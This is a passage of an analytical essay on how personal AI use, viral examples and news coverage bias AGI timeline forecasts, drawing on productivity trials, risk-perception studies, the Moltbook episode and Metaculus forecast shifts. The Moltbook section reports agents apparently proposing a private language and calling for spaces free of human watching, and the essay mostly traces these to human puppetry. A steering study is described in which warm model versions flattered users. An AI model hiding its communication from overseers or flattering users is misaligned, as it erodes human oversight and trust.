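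Some people still assign tasks poorly after repeated experience with an AI. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 participants assigned mathematics problems to either a human or an AI. Humans solved 78% of the problems marked blue and 23% of those marked green, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best policy was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI. Participants made 60 choices and learned after each one whether their pick had succeeded. Even so, 34% of those who had dealt with an AI that had a name and typed out its answers like a person went on to assign it both colours, compared with 15% when the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box".

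Strange failures can mislead people in the opposite direction. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which a parenting chatbot had misunderstood the question. Other parents had rated the answers as equally useless, but some were much further from what a reasonable person would say. Participants who saw these stranger answers lowered their estimates of the chatbot's performance 80% more than those who saw the reasonable mistakes. They were also less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot (39% against 49%), although most of its answers were very useful. So a forecaster who watches an agent fail at something a child could do may move her predicted date for AGI too far into the future.

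### Which abilities seem to go together

People do not generalise from every success. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked them to revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, in subjects from law to arithmetic. For most randomly drawn pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. The researchers had to search for pairs that would lead people to change their estimates, and they collected 18,972 responses.

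When people did generalise, they sometimes generalised to the wrong questions. After seeing the model Llama-2 correctly answer an economics question about saving and spending, some participants became more confident that it could work out a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. In another case, the model correctly tracked which positions football players had swapped, then failed on an almost identical question.

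Vafa and colleagues also tested whether better models lead to better judgments. They trained a small language model on the survey responses to simulate people's beliefs, then scored how well those beliefs matched the answers of eight AI models. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest for users who would rely on a model if they thought it more likely right than wrong, but lowest for users who needed to be 99% sure. This suggests that a strong model can make people overconfident, but the evidence is weak because the beliefs were simulated and all eight scores in the 99% case lay between 0.379 and 0.392.

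*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports a related mistake. People expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This matters more for AGI forecasts than for everyday use. Someone who wants help with bank statements only needs to know whether the agent can handle them, but a forecaster has to judge its ability across the whole range of cognitive work after seeing only a few parts of that range.

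### Felt and measured time savings

A user's impression can be wrong even about the tasks she gave the AI. The clearest evidence comes from an earlier METR trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from software projects they knew well and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. The developers mostly worked in Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI features, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models available between February and June 2025.

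The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 when AI was allowed, compared with 80 by the developers' own estimate.

They were much better at telling long tasks from short ones. Their predictions of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They experienced the length of each task directly, but to know whether AI had saved time, they also needed to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and they had done each task only one way. The forecaster has the same problem, because she never matched the charity's records by hand.

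Becker and colleagues looked into why AI had slowed the work down. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Some said working with AI took less effort, which may be part of why it felt faster, but the evidence on this was mixed.

The slowdown depended on the setting. The developers had spent an average of five years on their projects, which averaged more than a million lines of code, so they knew a lot that the AI didn't. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) ran a trial with 96 Google engineers on a single complex task and estimated that AI reduced working time by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error.

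The slowdown also belongs to the tools of early 2025. METR's trial from August 2025 included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. Its estimates point towards a speedup:

| Effect of AI on working time | Estimate | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast for the first trial | −39% | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast for the first trial | −38% | |
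| Developers' forecast for the first trial | −24% | |
| Developers' impression after the first trial | −20% | |
| Measured in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Measured in the second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Measured in the second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the true effect. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and others held back the tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long each task took. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up by more than the trial showed. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer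 productivity experiment* (2026) reanalyses the data, deliberately choosing assumptions about the missing tasks and developers that favour AI, and finds a speedup of about 20%. Its author does not offer this figure as a best guess.

METR's report on the second trial doesn't compare felt and measured time again, so it doesn't show whether the gap has narrowed. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap on much simpler tasks, such as adding two numbers or finding a spelling mistake. People predicted that AI would save them 55.7 seconds per task. When the researchers randomly assigned other people to work with or without AI, it saved 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant.

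Using AI did not correct the error. In a further experiment, Yu and colleagues had some participants do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for the next two. Those who had started with AI chose it again on 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although people who used AI on these later tasks took about seven seconds longer. The experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and every task took less than five minutes, so typing the request took up much of any time saved. They are poor evidence about agents that do weeks of work, but they show that a little experience can strengthen a mistaken impression.

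### The choice of scale

The size of an impression also depends on what the user compares. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 about what they gained from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median answers about the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. The answers differ partly because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. A researcher might have an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken days by hand but adds little to the project. Similarly, the forecaster should count two weeks of work as saved only if she would really have spent two weeks on the charity's accounts.

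Even the lower figures may be too high. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

The amount by which impressions are too favourable probably varies, so the error may not cancel out when a user compares a new model with an old one. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff knew about the gap in the first trial and lowered their estimates closer to the truth, though they may have lowered them too far or do different work. If expectations affect impressions in this way, excitement about a launch could make a new model feel like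 a bigger improvement than it is.

Errors of this kind affect what the forecaster can learn from her evening less than her choice of job does. Two working weeks are about 80 hours, or 120 times the forty minutes the agent took. The developers in METR's first trial underestimated their working time with AI by about a third. An error of that size would reduce a 120-fold saving to a still enormous 80-fold one. It would matter much more if she were trying to judge by feel whether a new model was 20% more useful than the last.

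### Beliefs about AI in general

An encounter with one system could also change what a person believes about AI as a whole. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this for beliefs about AI consciousness. They altered the internal activity of a Llama model so that it acted either warm and eager for a relationship or cold and formal. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

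At the end, people who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions believed more strongly that AI systems really are conscious, averaging 4.93 percentage points higher than people who had talked to the relationship-avoiding versions. The two groups differed more, by 11 points, in how conscious AI seemed to them. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

The warm versions were hardly more capable than the cold ones. Within the range of settings used in the trial, scores on most standard benchmarks stayed within 2% to 5% of the unaltered model's, and participants found the warm and cold versions about equally helpful. The AI's manner was therefore enough to change a general belief about AI. This comes close to testing the effect of vividness separately from that of evidence, though the warm versions were also more inclined to flatter and may have encouraged the belief in conversation.

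In a separate study of 1,506 people who talked to the AI in one session, the corresponding difference was 0.88 points and not statistically significant. Kirk and colleagues measured this difference about a month after the session, so they could have missed a change that faded within days. They also did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the comparison between one session and four weeks is less reliable than the comparison between warm and cold versions.

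If AGI forecasts worked the same way, months of daily use would change them more than a single astonishing session. But Kirk and colleagues did not measure timelines, and an AI's friendly manner may affect beliefs about whether it has feelings more than beliefs about when AI will match skilled workers. To test the effect on timelines directly, researchers could give a new model to a random half of a group of forecasters for a month, then compare the two halves' median forecast dates for AGI.

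### The case for hands-on use

Despite these errors, a forecaster who never used AI would miss a lot. Benchmarks exist only for tasks that someone has thought to test and found a way to score. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants a model to answer clients' emails. No standard benchmark covers that job, and nobody could build one for every such use, but the owner can learn something by trying the model on last week's emails.

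Real use also exposes failures that may not show up in a test score. Becker and colleagues mention early results in which agents running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often wrote code that did the main thing a developer had asked for, but left out documentation and important tests or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that checks only whether the code runs would count such work as a success. The developers in the trial also reported that AI failed to use the unwritten knowledge they relied on. Anyone forecasting when AI will replace programmers needs to know about these gaps, and may notice them sooner by working with an agent than by reading its scores.

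First-hand use is also more up to date than most careful studies. METR measured a 19% slowdown with the tools of early 2025 and then, among returning developers, an 18% reduction in working time with those of late 2025, although the second estimate comes from only ten developers and is very uncertain. If both estimates are right, anyone who applied the first result to the later tools was wrong by 37 percentage points. The developers' impressions in the first trial were wrong by 39. An accurate measurement of an old system can therefore mislead about as much as a biased impression of a current one.

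Some people's impressions of AI are both biased and old. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that people who use AI every day are more likely to pay for the best models, while others may know only the basic tool that comes with their email account. Someone who last tried a free chatbot in 2023 has little basis for judging an agent at the end of 2026. An evening with a current model could correct a larger error in this person's impression than it introduces, if they try it on several kinds of work, including some they expect it to fail at.

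## What do viral examples and news coverage add?

A forecaster can try only a few AI systems on a few kinds of work. Most of what she knows about AI comes from other people's news articles, screenshots and posts. These cover far more systems and kinds of work than her own evening with the coding agent did, but people share what is striking, and she rarely learns what they left out.

### Causes of death in the news

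Psychologists have studied this problem using causes of death, because people's judgments can be checked against official statistics. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people in Oregon to judge how often 41 causes, from botulism to heart disease, killed Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the 111 students in one experiment picked stroke as the more common cause. On average, the students thought accidents killed 25 times as many people as strokes. Most also thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, though asthma killed about 20 times as many.

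The researchers then went through 184 days of the local newspaper from 1975. Homicide killed 23% fewer people than suicide, but the newspaper reported 9.6 times as many deaths from homicide and gave them 15 times as much space. It reported no deaths from 19 of the 41 causes, including diabetes and breast cancer. News coverage is still far from proportional to deaths. A chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, shows that homicide's share of coverage in the *New York Times* was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times.

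People generally overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones, so Lichtenstein and colleagues measured how far each estimate lay above or below that trend. In two groups of participants, these errors correlated at 0.59 and 0.56 with the number of deaths the newspaper had reported from each cause. None of the other seven measures correlated as strongly with the errors. The newspaper's counts correlated at only 0.33 with the true frequencies.

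These correlations cannot show that the newspaper caused the errors. Editors may cover the deaths that readers already fear, or a violent death may attract reporters and stick in people's minds for the same reasons. The figures also compare causes of death, not readers, so they don't show whether people who read more news made larger errors. To test whether coverage causes errors, researchers would have to vary what people read, or follow coverage and beliefs over time.

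Later data cast doubt on the link. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, analysed the 1978 data alongside two replications, from Germany and Switzerland, that had measured both coverage and judgments. In all three datasets, the media covered dramatic deaths more than their numbers warranted, but people overestimated them relative to undramatic deaths only in the 1978 data. The combined results were about seven times as probable if drama made no difference to people's errors as if it did. Pachur had co-written both replications, and the analysis compared only the rank order of the causes of death, which can hide differences in size.

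In all three datasets, the number of deaths from each cause among people they knew was a better guide to people's judgments. So people seem able to discount what they have only read about. Pachur found that acquaintances were a fairly good sample of how people die, but they may be a poor sample of what AI can do, because a forecaster who works in software hears mostly from programmers, whose work suits AI agents unusually well. Most people also have no experience to weigh against coverage of some possible AI abilities, such as agents organising among themselves.

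### The best three out of 1.2 billion

In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each of them makes one attempt a week at a feat that succeeds once in a million attempts, there will be about 1,200 successes a week. If a new model doubles the success rate, there will be about 2,400, but a forecaster who sees only the best three will still see three impressive successes.

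The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. Even if people posted only one success in a hundred, there would be about 12 posts a week at the old rate and 24 at the new one. The chance of at least three posts is more than 99.9% either way, so seeing three gives her almost no reason to think the rate has doubled.

How much a success shows depends on the number of attempts behind it. Suppose people make a certain number of attempts, and the forecaster hears about it if at least one succeeds:

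| Attempts | Chance of a success at one in a million | Chance of a success at two in a million | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 2.00 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 18.1% | 1.90 |
| 1 million | 63.2% | 86.5% | 1.37 |
| 3 million | 95.0% | 99.8% | 1.05 |
| 1.2 billion | almost 100% | almost 100% | 1.00 |

The quality of the best examples adds a little information, since the best of 2,400 successes will tend to be better than the best of 1,200. But if quality follows a bell curve, the difference is only about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be hard to notice in a screenshot. A full count of successes would be much more useful, but it would have to be adjusted for the number of users. If 50% more people used AI, there would be 50% more of these successes even if the models hadn't improved.

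The same arithmetic applies to failures. A blunder that a model makes once in a million attempts also happens 1,200 times a week. An absurd answer that goes viral, like those users shared after GPT-5's release in August 2025, is therefore equally poor evidence that progress has stalled.

### What makes an example informative

Suppose a popular video shows an agent completing a small company's tax return, and a forecaster wants to know whether the agent can complete such returns half the time or only one time in twenty. So many people are trying that someone would have made the video in either case. Now suppose an accountant picks ten returns in advance, gives them to the agent and reports that it completed five. That result is about 4,000 times as probable if the agent succeeds half the time as if it succeeds one time in twenty. The accountant's report is much stronger evidence than the video,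 though far fewer people would see it.

The accountant's test is informative because the forecaster knows how many attempts were made and how many failed. It also has someone other than the video's maker repeat the feat. But the test is informative only if the forecaster would have heard about the result whatever it was. If a thousand accountants ran the test and only the one with the best score published it, she would be no better informed than before.

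She also needs to know how much help the agent had. If the person in the video sorted the receipts, corrected two mistakes and told the agent which form to use, an agent that usually fails alone might have succeeded. The video would then be evidence about what a person and an agent can do together, which matters for some forecasts but doesn't show how well the agent works alone.

An important exception is when the forecaster believes that AI cannot do something at all. A single genuine success then proves her wrong, however many other attempts failed. For example, if she thought an AI system could not prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, one correct proof would show she was wrong, even if it was the system's ten-thousandth attempt.

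A reported success has to be verified, because people also report things that never happened. Suppose a report of an astonishing feat has a 90% chance of appearing if AI can do it and a 60% chance if AI can't, because people fake or misunderstand results. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5. If an independent check would confirm every true report and catch 99% of the false ones, a report that passes has a likelihood ratio of 150. Even a verified report shows only that the feat is possible, and a forecast of AGI also depends on how reliably and cheaply AI can repeat it.

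### "Something Big Is Happening"

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model that its *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) calls "the most capable agentic coding model to date". Five days later Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. Fortune published a shortened version the next day.

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) wrote that AI now did all the technical work of his job. He would describe an app in plain English, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections. A couple of months earlier he had still been guiding the AI and editing its output. He compared the moment to February 2020, just before Covid changed daily life.

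Shumer concluded from this experience that workers in law, finance, medicine and other fields were about to go through what programmers had. He cited predictions by AI developers that this would take one to five years, and thought the capability for "massive disruption" could exist by the end of 2026. He described a managing partner at a large law firm who used AI for hours every day and found that it became much more capable every couple of months.

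Shumer's account is better evidence than a typical screenshot because he tests every major model and was drawing on many hours of work with current ones. But in the version of the essay that Fortune published, he doesn't report how many attempts he made or how many failed, and he says little about his own part in the work.

Shumer's earlier review of the model, *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026), fills some of these gaps. He was just as enthusiastic in it and declared that "full autonomy" had arrived. However, he explained that he wrote extremely detailed prompts and set up tests in advance, so that the model could check its own work and keep trying until it passed. He also wrote that the model sometimes made poor decisions when it designed other agents and had broken some that he cared about. He preferred its rivals for visual design, and some runs took more than eight hours.

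The tests matter for Shumer's conclusion about other professions. He wrote that the model was excellent without them but became "a different class of tool" with them. Hundreds of tests can check a program in a few minutes, but a lawyer has no similar way to find out whether a contract will protect a client ten years from now. If tests account for much of the model's success at programming, that success is weaker evidence about law. The gap that Redwood Research found between easily checked software and hard research supports Shumer's account of programming but gives reason to doubt that other work would follow as quickly.

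Shumer's essay had nearly 50 million views when the AI critic Gary Marcus replied to it. Two days after Shumer posted it, it had 73 million, according to a column reposted as QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), which warns that X's figures are not always reliable.

Critics mostly disputed the conclusions Shumer drew from his experience. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and objected that it gave no data on reliability. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in their reply *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI could complete long and complex tasks at record speed, but called the essay's tone and other conclusions irresponsible. Techdirt's *If You're Going To Defend AI And Whine About Its Critics* recommended the essay but wanted more honesty about AI's harms. The blogger Manton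 (2026), in *AI and taste*, was struck by Shumer's remark that the new model showed something like judgment and taste, and found some of the essay's points good and others perhaps too dramatic.

The essay's popularity adds very little evidence for a forecaster who came across it because it was popular. Many people write about every major model, and the most dramatic account is most likely to reach her, so she would probably have seen a similar essay even if the model had been a smaller advance. The details of what Shumer asked for, what he got and how often the model failed are better evidence, but she would have to read the less famous review to find them.

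### Moltbook

Shumer's readers had to decide how far to generalise from an experience that was probably real, whereas people reading about Moltbook first had to find out what had happened.

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that can give an AI model access to its owner's files, passwords and online accounts. Within days, the site claimed 1.5 million agents.

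Screenshots that spread across social media seemed to show agents on Moltbook discussing their own consciousness, publishing manifestos against humanity and starting a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, one agent complained that humans were taking screenshots, and others proposed a private language for agents. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI progress is supposed to escape human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

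The security company Wiz soon found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook* that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script, and that outsiders could change posts. Platformer found that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake. Karpathy shared a post calling for places where agents could talk without humans watching. According to an *MIT Technology Review* investigation described by Business Today (2026), the post came from a human pretending to be a bot.

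Even genuine bots often did what people had told them to. In *On Moltbook*, Schneier (2026) quotes the same magazine's description of their posts as "more puppetry than autonomy".

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure the human role from when agents posted. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals, and a person stepping in will disturb the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that waits 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.2, while one that waits five minutes three times and then 15 hours scores more than 1.5.

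Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence. The rest fell in between. Li also traced six themes that had gone viral to the first accounts that posted about them:

- Talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion each began with an account that posted irregularly.
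- Manifestos against humanity began with an account in the middle range, and became seven times rarer after the site shut down for 44 hours and owners had to reconnect their agents.
- Agents' habit of writing about "my human" echoed a phrase in the site's own instructions.
- The evidence on secret languages was mixed.

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent. These results are less precise than they look, because an agent can post irregularly for technical reasons, and the timing scores had no clear relation to how promotional an account's posts were or to who owned it. Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method, but says in one passage that the agents under human influence came back first and in another that the autonomous ones did. The share of autonomous agents is therefore uncertain, though Wiz and *MIT Technology Review* used other methods and found strong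 signs of human involvement.

Karpathy revised his view of Moltbook within days. After testing such agents on an isolated computer, he agreed that the site was "a dumpster fire" and urged people not to run the software on their own machines. Neither remark was a forecast of when AGI would arrive, so they show that his impression of the site changed, but not that his timeline did.

Moltbook was still informative about some things. Tens of thousands of agents did read and answer one another's posts, and many had access to their owners' private data. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), saw the site as an early warning about the risks of AI agents. His concern applies whether or not the agents came up with Crustafarianism themselves.

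In Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, the blogger Scott Alexander proposed a practical test for claims about what the agents were doing. If an agent complains that its owner makes it work on a cryptocurrency site, the test is whether it really has that job and whether the complaint affects what happens next. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found few lasting effects on the agents. They hardly adapted to one another or to feedback, and none gained lasting influence over the rest.

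### Many posts about one event

During Moltbook's first week, a forecaster might have read ten posts about it by different people. Suppose she thinks each post is 1.5 times as likely if agents can organise themselves as if they can't. If the posts were independent, she could multiply their likelihood ratios to get 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, which would raise a probability of 50% to 98%. But if all ten people were reacting to the same screenshot, she has only one piece of evidence, and her probability should rise only to 60%. If the screenshot is fake, even that increase is unjustified.

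The mistake is easy to make because each post has a different author, wording and date. Memory may add to it, since Lichtenstein and colleagues cite laboratory findings that people judge an item to be more frequent when its repetitions are spread out than when they are close together. A story that returns every few days, first as a screenshot, then as a news article and later as a podcast, might therefore seem more common than one that appears ten times in an afternoon. However, those experiments used lists of items such as words. Causes of death that kill many people at once did not fit the pattern, because participants tended to overestimate them.

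Counting accounts or comments doesn't solve the problem either. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments on Moltbook, nearly all on a single day. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests that one operator ran all four.

News coverage can repeat corrections in the same way. Roytburg reported Wiz's count of 17,000 people on 2 February, Fortune repeated it the next day, and Fortune (2026) repeated it again on 6 February. Someone who read all three articles learned the result of only one investigation. Li's analysis of posting times added separate evidence, because it could have shown that most agents kept to their schedules even if Wiz had counted the owners correctly.

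## Did forecasts move right after salient launches?

If launches and their coverage push forecasts too far, forecasts should at least move soon after launches. Several groups have published dated forecasts, and some of their medians have fallen by more than a decade within a year. But some of the steepest falls did not follow the most famous launches, and a group's median can fall even if nobody in it changes their mind.

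### Metaculus before and after ChatGPT

Metaculus is a website where anyone can post forecasts, which it combines into a "Community Prediction". Two of its most popular questions ask when AGI will arrive, and they set different tests:

- The weak AGI question asks for one system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test, resolve ambiguous sentences, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.
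- The harder AGI question asks for one system that can pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who try to expose it, answer expert questions in many fields, solve programming problems and assemble a model car.

A system could pass either test without being able to do most people's jobs, so these dates should be earlier than forecast dates for AGI in the usual sense.

In spring 2023, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported that the median for the harder question had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, so the two launches look like the obvious cause. However, Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, recorded both medians as they stood a month before ChatGPT:

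| Date of the forecast | Median for weak AGI | Median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |

On the harder question, the median forecast fell by nearly 26 years, about 17 of them before ChatGPT came out. On the weak AGI question, it fell by 17 years, about 14 of them before ChatGPT. The launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4 may explain the remaining eight or nine years on the harder question, which is still a large change, but the median had been falling at least as fast in the months before the launches.

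Part of the earlier fall came within a few days. On 12 April 2022, Leong (2022) noted in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the median had dropped by six years to 2036. Google had just published a paper on PaLM, a language model much like OpenAI's GPT-3 but trained with more computing power. In May, DeepMind introduced Gato, a single model that could play Atari games, caption images and stack blocks with a robot arm. Alexander noted in *Through a Glass Darkly* that neither model caught the public's attention as ChatGPT and GPT-4 later did. Yet the weak AGI median fell sharply around the time of these papers and hardly moved after ChatGPT or GPT-4.

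Alexander collected the forecasters' comments, which are mostly about evidence. One argued that Google could now turn money into better AI almost automatically, without waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. Another had expected the result based on earlier research but thought confirming it removed some uncertainty. A third, one of the site's top 100 forecasters, thought the community had been "wildly out of line with progress in the field" before the drop, which would make the drop a late correction.

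Trying an astonishing product therefore probably did not cause the steepest part of the fall. Salience may still have played a role, because a paper the public ignores can dominate conversation among people who forecast AI. One commenter on Leong's post suspected that alarm on forums and blogs had drawn many people to the question.

An earlier drop fits overreaction better. The median forecast for weak AGI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 came out in 2020, then rose by about 15 years before the fall of 2022. Alexander concluded that forecasters had overreacted to GPT-3.

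Hadshar also reports how participants in a 2022 tournament answered the same question shortly before and shortly after ChatGPT's release. Superforecasters and experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, which would probably require very powerful AI. The superforecasters' median was 2.75% by the end of October and 3% in a follow-up survey between November and February. The experts' median fell from 16.9% to 10%. Neither result suggests that ChatGPT made people expect a sudden transformation. But only 10 experts answered the question in the tournament, compared with 58 in the follow-up, and some people may have completed the follow-up before ChatGPT came out.

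A launch can also affect when someone updates a forecast without being the reason for the change. In a comment that Alexander quotes, Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, observed that "splashy events cause people to revisit their timelines" and discuss them. Kokotajlo returned to the weak AGI question in April and May 2022 after two years without forecasting on it. He shortened his timeline mostly because he thought the question through again. Someone looking only at the dates would attribute the change to PaLM or Gato, but it came largely from arguments he could have considered a year earlier.

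### Who had just predicted?

The Community Prediction can also move because different people are predicting. Metaculus illustrates this with three imaginary forecasters. Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the Community Prediction starts at 70%. It falls to 60% when Cedar joins on the second day with a forecast of 20%, and to 50% when Bailey leaves after three days, although none of them changes their forecast.

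On real questions the effect can be stronger, because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight. It keeps only each person's latest forecast and numbers these from oldest to newest. The weight of each one then depends on its number, n:

weight of forecast n ∝ e^√n

With 354 forecasts, the newest counts about 250 times as much as the middle one when ordered by date. As a rule of thumb, the Community Prediction changes substantially after about √n new or updated forecasts on a question with n forecasters, which is only about 19 here.

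The economist Basil Halperin raised this problem in a comment on Leong's post about the six-year drop. He noted that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month, and asked whether existing forecasters had shortened their timelines or new ones with shorter timelines had joined. If none of the original 284 had returned to the question, the 70 newcomers would make up 20% of the forecasters but hold about 87% of the weight. The median could then have dropped by six years without anyone changing their mind. The comments that Alexander collected show that some forecasters did change their forecasts, but not how much of the drop those changes caused.

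A salient launch probably makes this problem worse. Someone who thinks a new model changes everything has a reason to log in and post an earlier date, while someone who is unimpressed may do nothing. Metaculus lets forecasters "reaffirm" an old forecast so that it counts as recent, but forecasts that aren't reaffirmed lose weight as others post. The site now also withdraws a forecast automatically after a tenth of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster renews it or has chosen a different setting. These rules help the Community Prediction respond to news, but they make it a poor measure of how much a typical forecaster's view changed after a launch.

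### AI researchers in 2022 and 2023

Surveys avoid the problem of who chooses to log in after a launch, because researchers decide whom to invite and when. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in summer 2022 and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the year by which respondents together gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" moved from 2060 to 2047. The paper defines the term as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2016 and 2022, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060.

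The surveys also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The date by which respondents gave this a 50% chance moved from 2164 to 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, this question and the one about tasks concern nearly the same event, but the 2023 answers were 69 years apart. Answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

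The wording of the question thus changed the answers more than 14 months of AI progress did. Wording does not explain the change between surveys, because Grace and colleagues used the same wordings in both years, and even the longer of the two estimated waits in 2023 was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. But the effect of wording suggests that many respondents had no settled view, and a striking event may sway such people more easily.

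Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. The surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, and their dates moved one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. The difference is also hard to interpret because distant dates could change more than near ones in response to either a vague impression that AI was advancing quickly or good evidence that a single system can learn many kinds of task.

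Grace and colleagues list several events that occurred between the two surveys: the launches of ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude, two widely publicised open letters on AI safety, and new moves towards regulation. Comparing the two surveys can't separate the effects of these events from one another, or from the effect of a year of published research.

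Respondents in 2023 also had real errors to correct. Alexander reports that ChatGPT achieved five of the survey's milestones about three months after the 2022 survey ended. The 2022 respondents had expected these to take between four and ten years. A researcher who noticed such a large error had good reason to shorten other forecasts too, though not necessarily by 13 years.

The people surveyed were mostly different each time. The 2023 survey covered researchers from six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two held views very similar to those of the rest. About 15% of the people contacted responded.

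An earlier study, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), shows why it matters to follow the same people. It found that people who had answered the 2016 survey and were contacted again in 2019 had moved their 50% date for high-level machine intelligence from 2062 to 2076. The median for the full 2019 survey, which Hadshar gives as 2060, would not have shown this change.

### The swings of 2025 and early 2026

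In late 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI introduced o1 and o3, the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A year later, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, recalled that short timelines to AGI had "swept the AI world" at the time. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company was confident it knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away. Wiblin had been excited too, because the models suddenly seemed able to do many things that earlier models had failed at horribly.

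The change is harder to see in the Metaculus figures. At the start of 2025, the median for the harder AGI question was July 2031, according to 80,000 Hours. That is only three months earlier than in spring 2023. The median may have risen in 2024 and fallen again after the reasoning models came out, but two figures nearly two years apart can't show whether it did.

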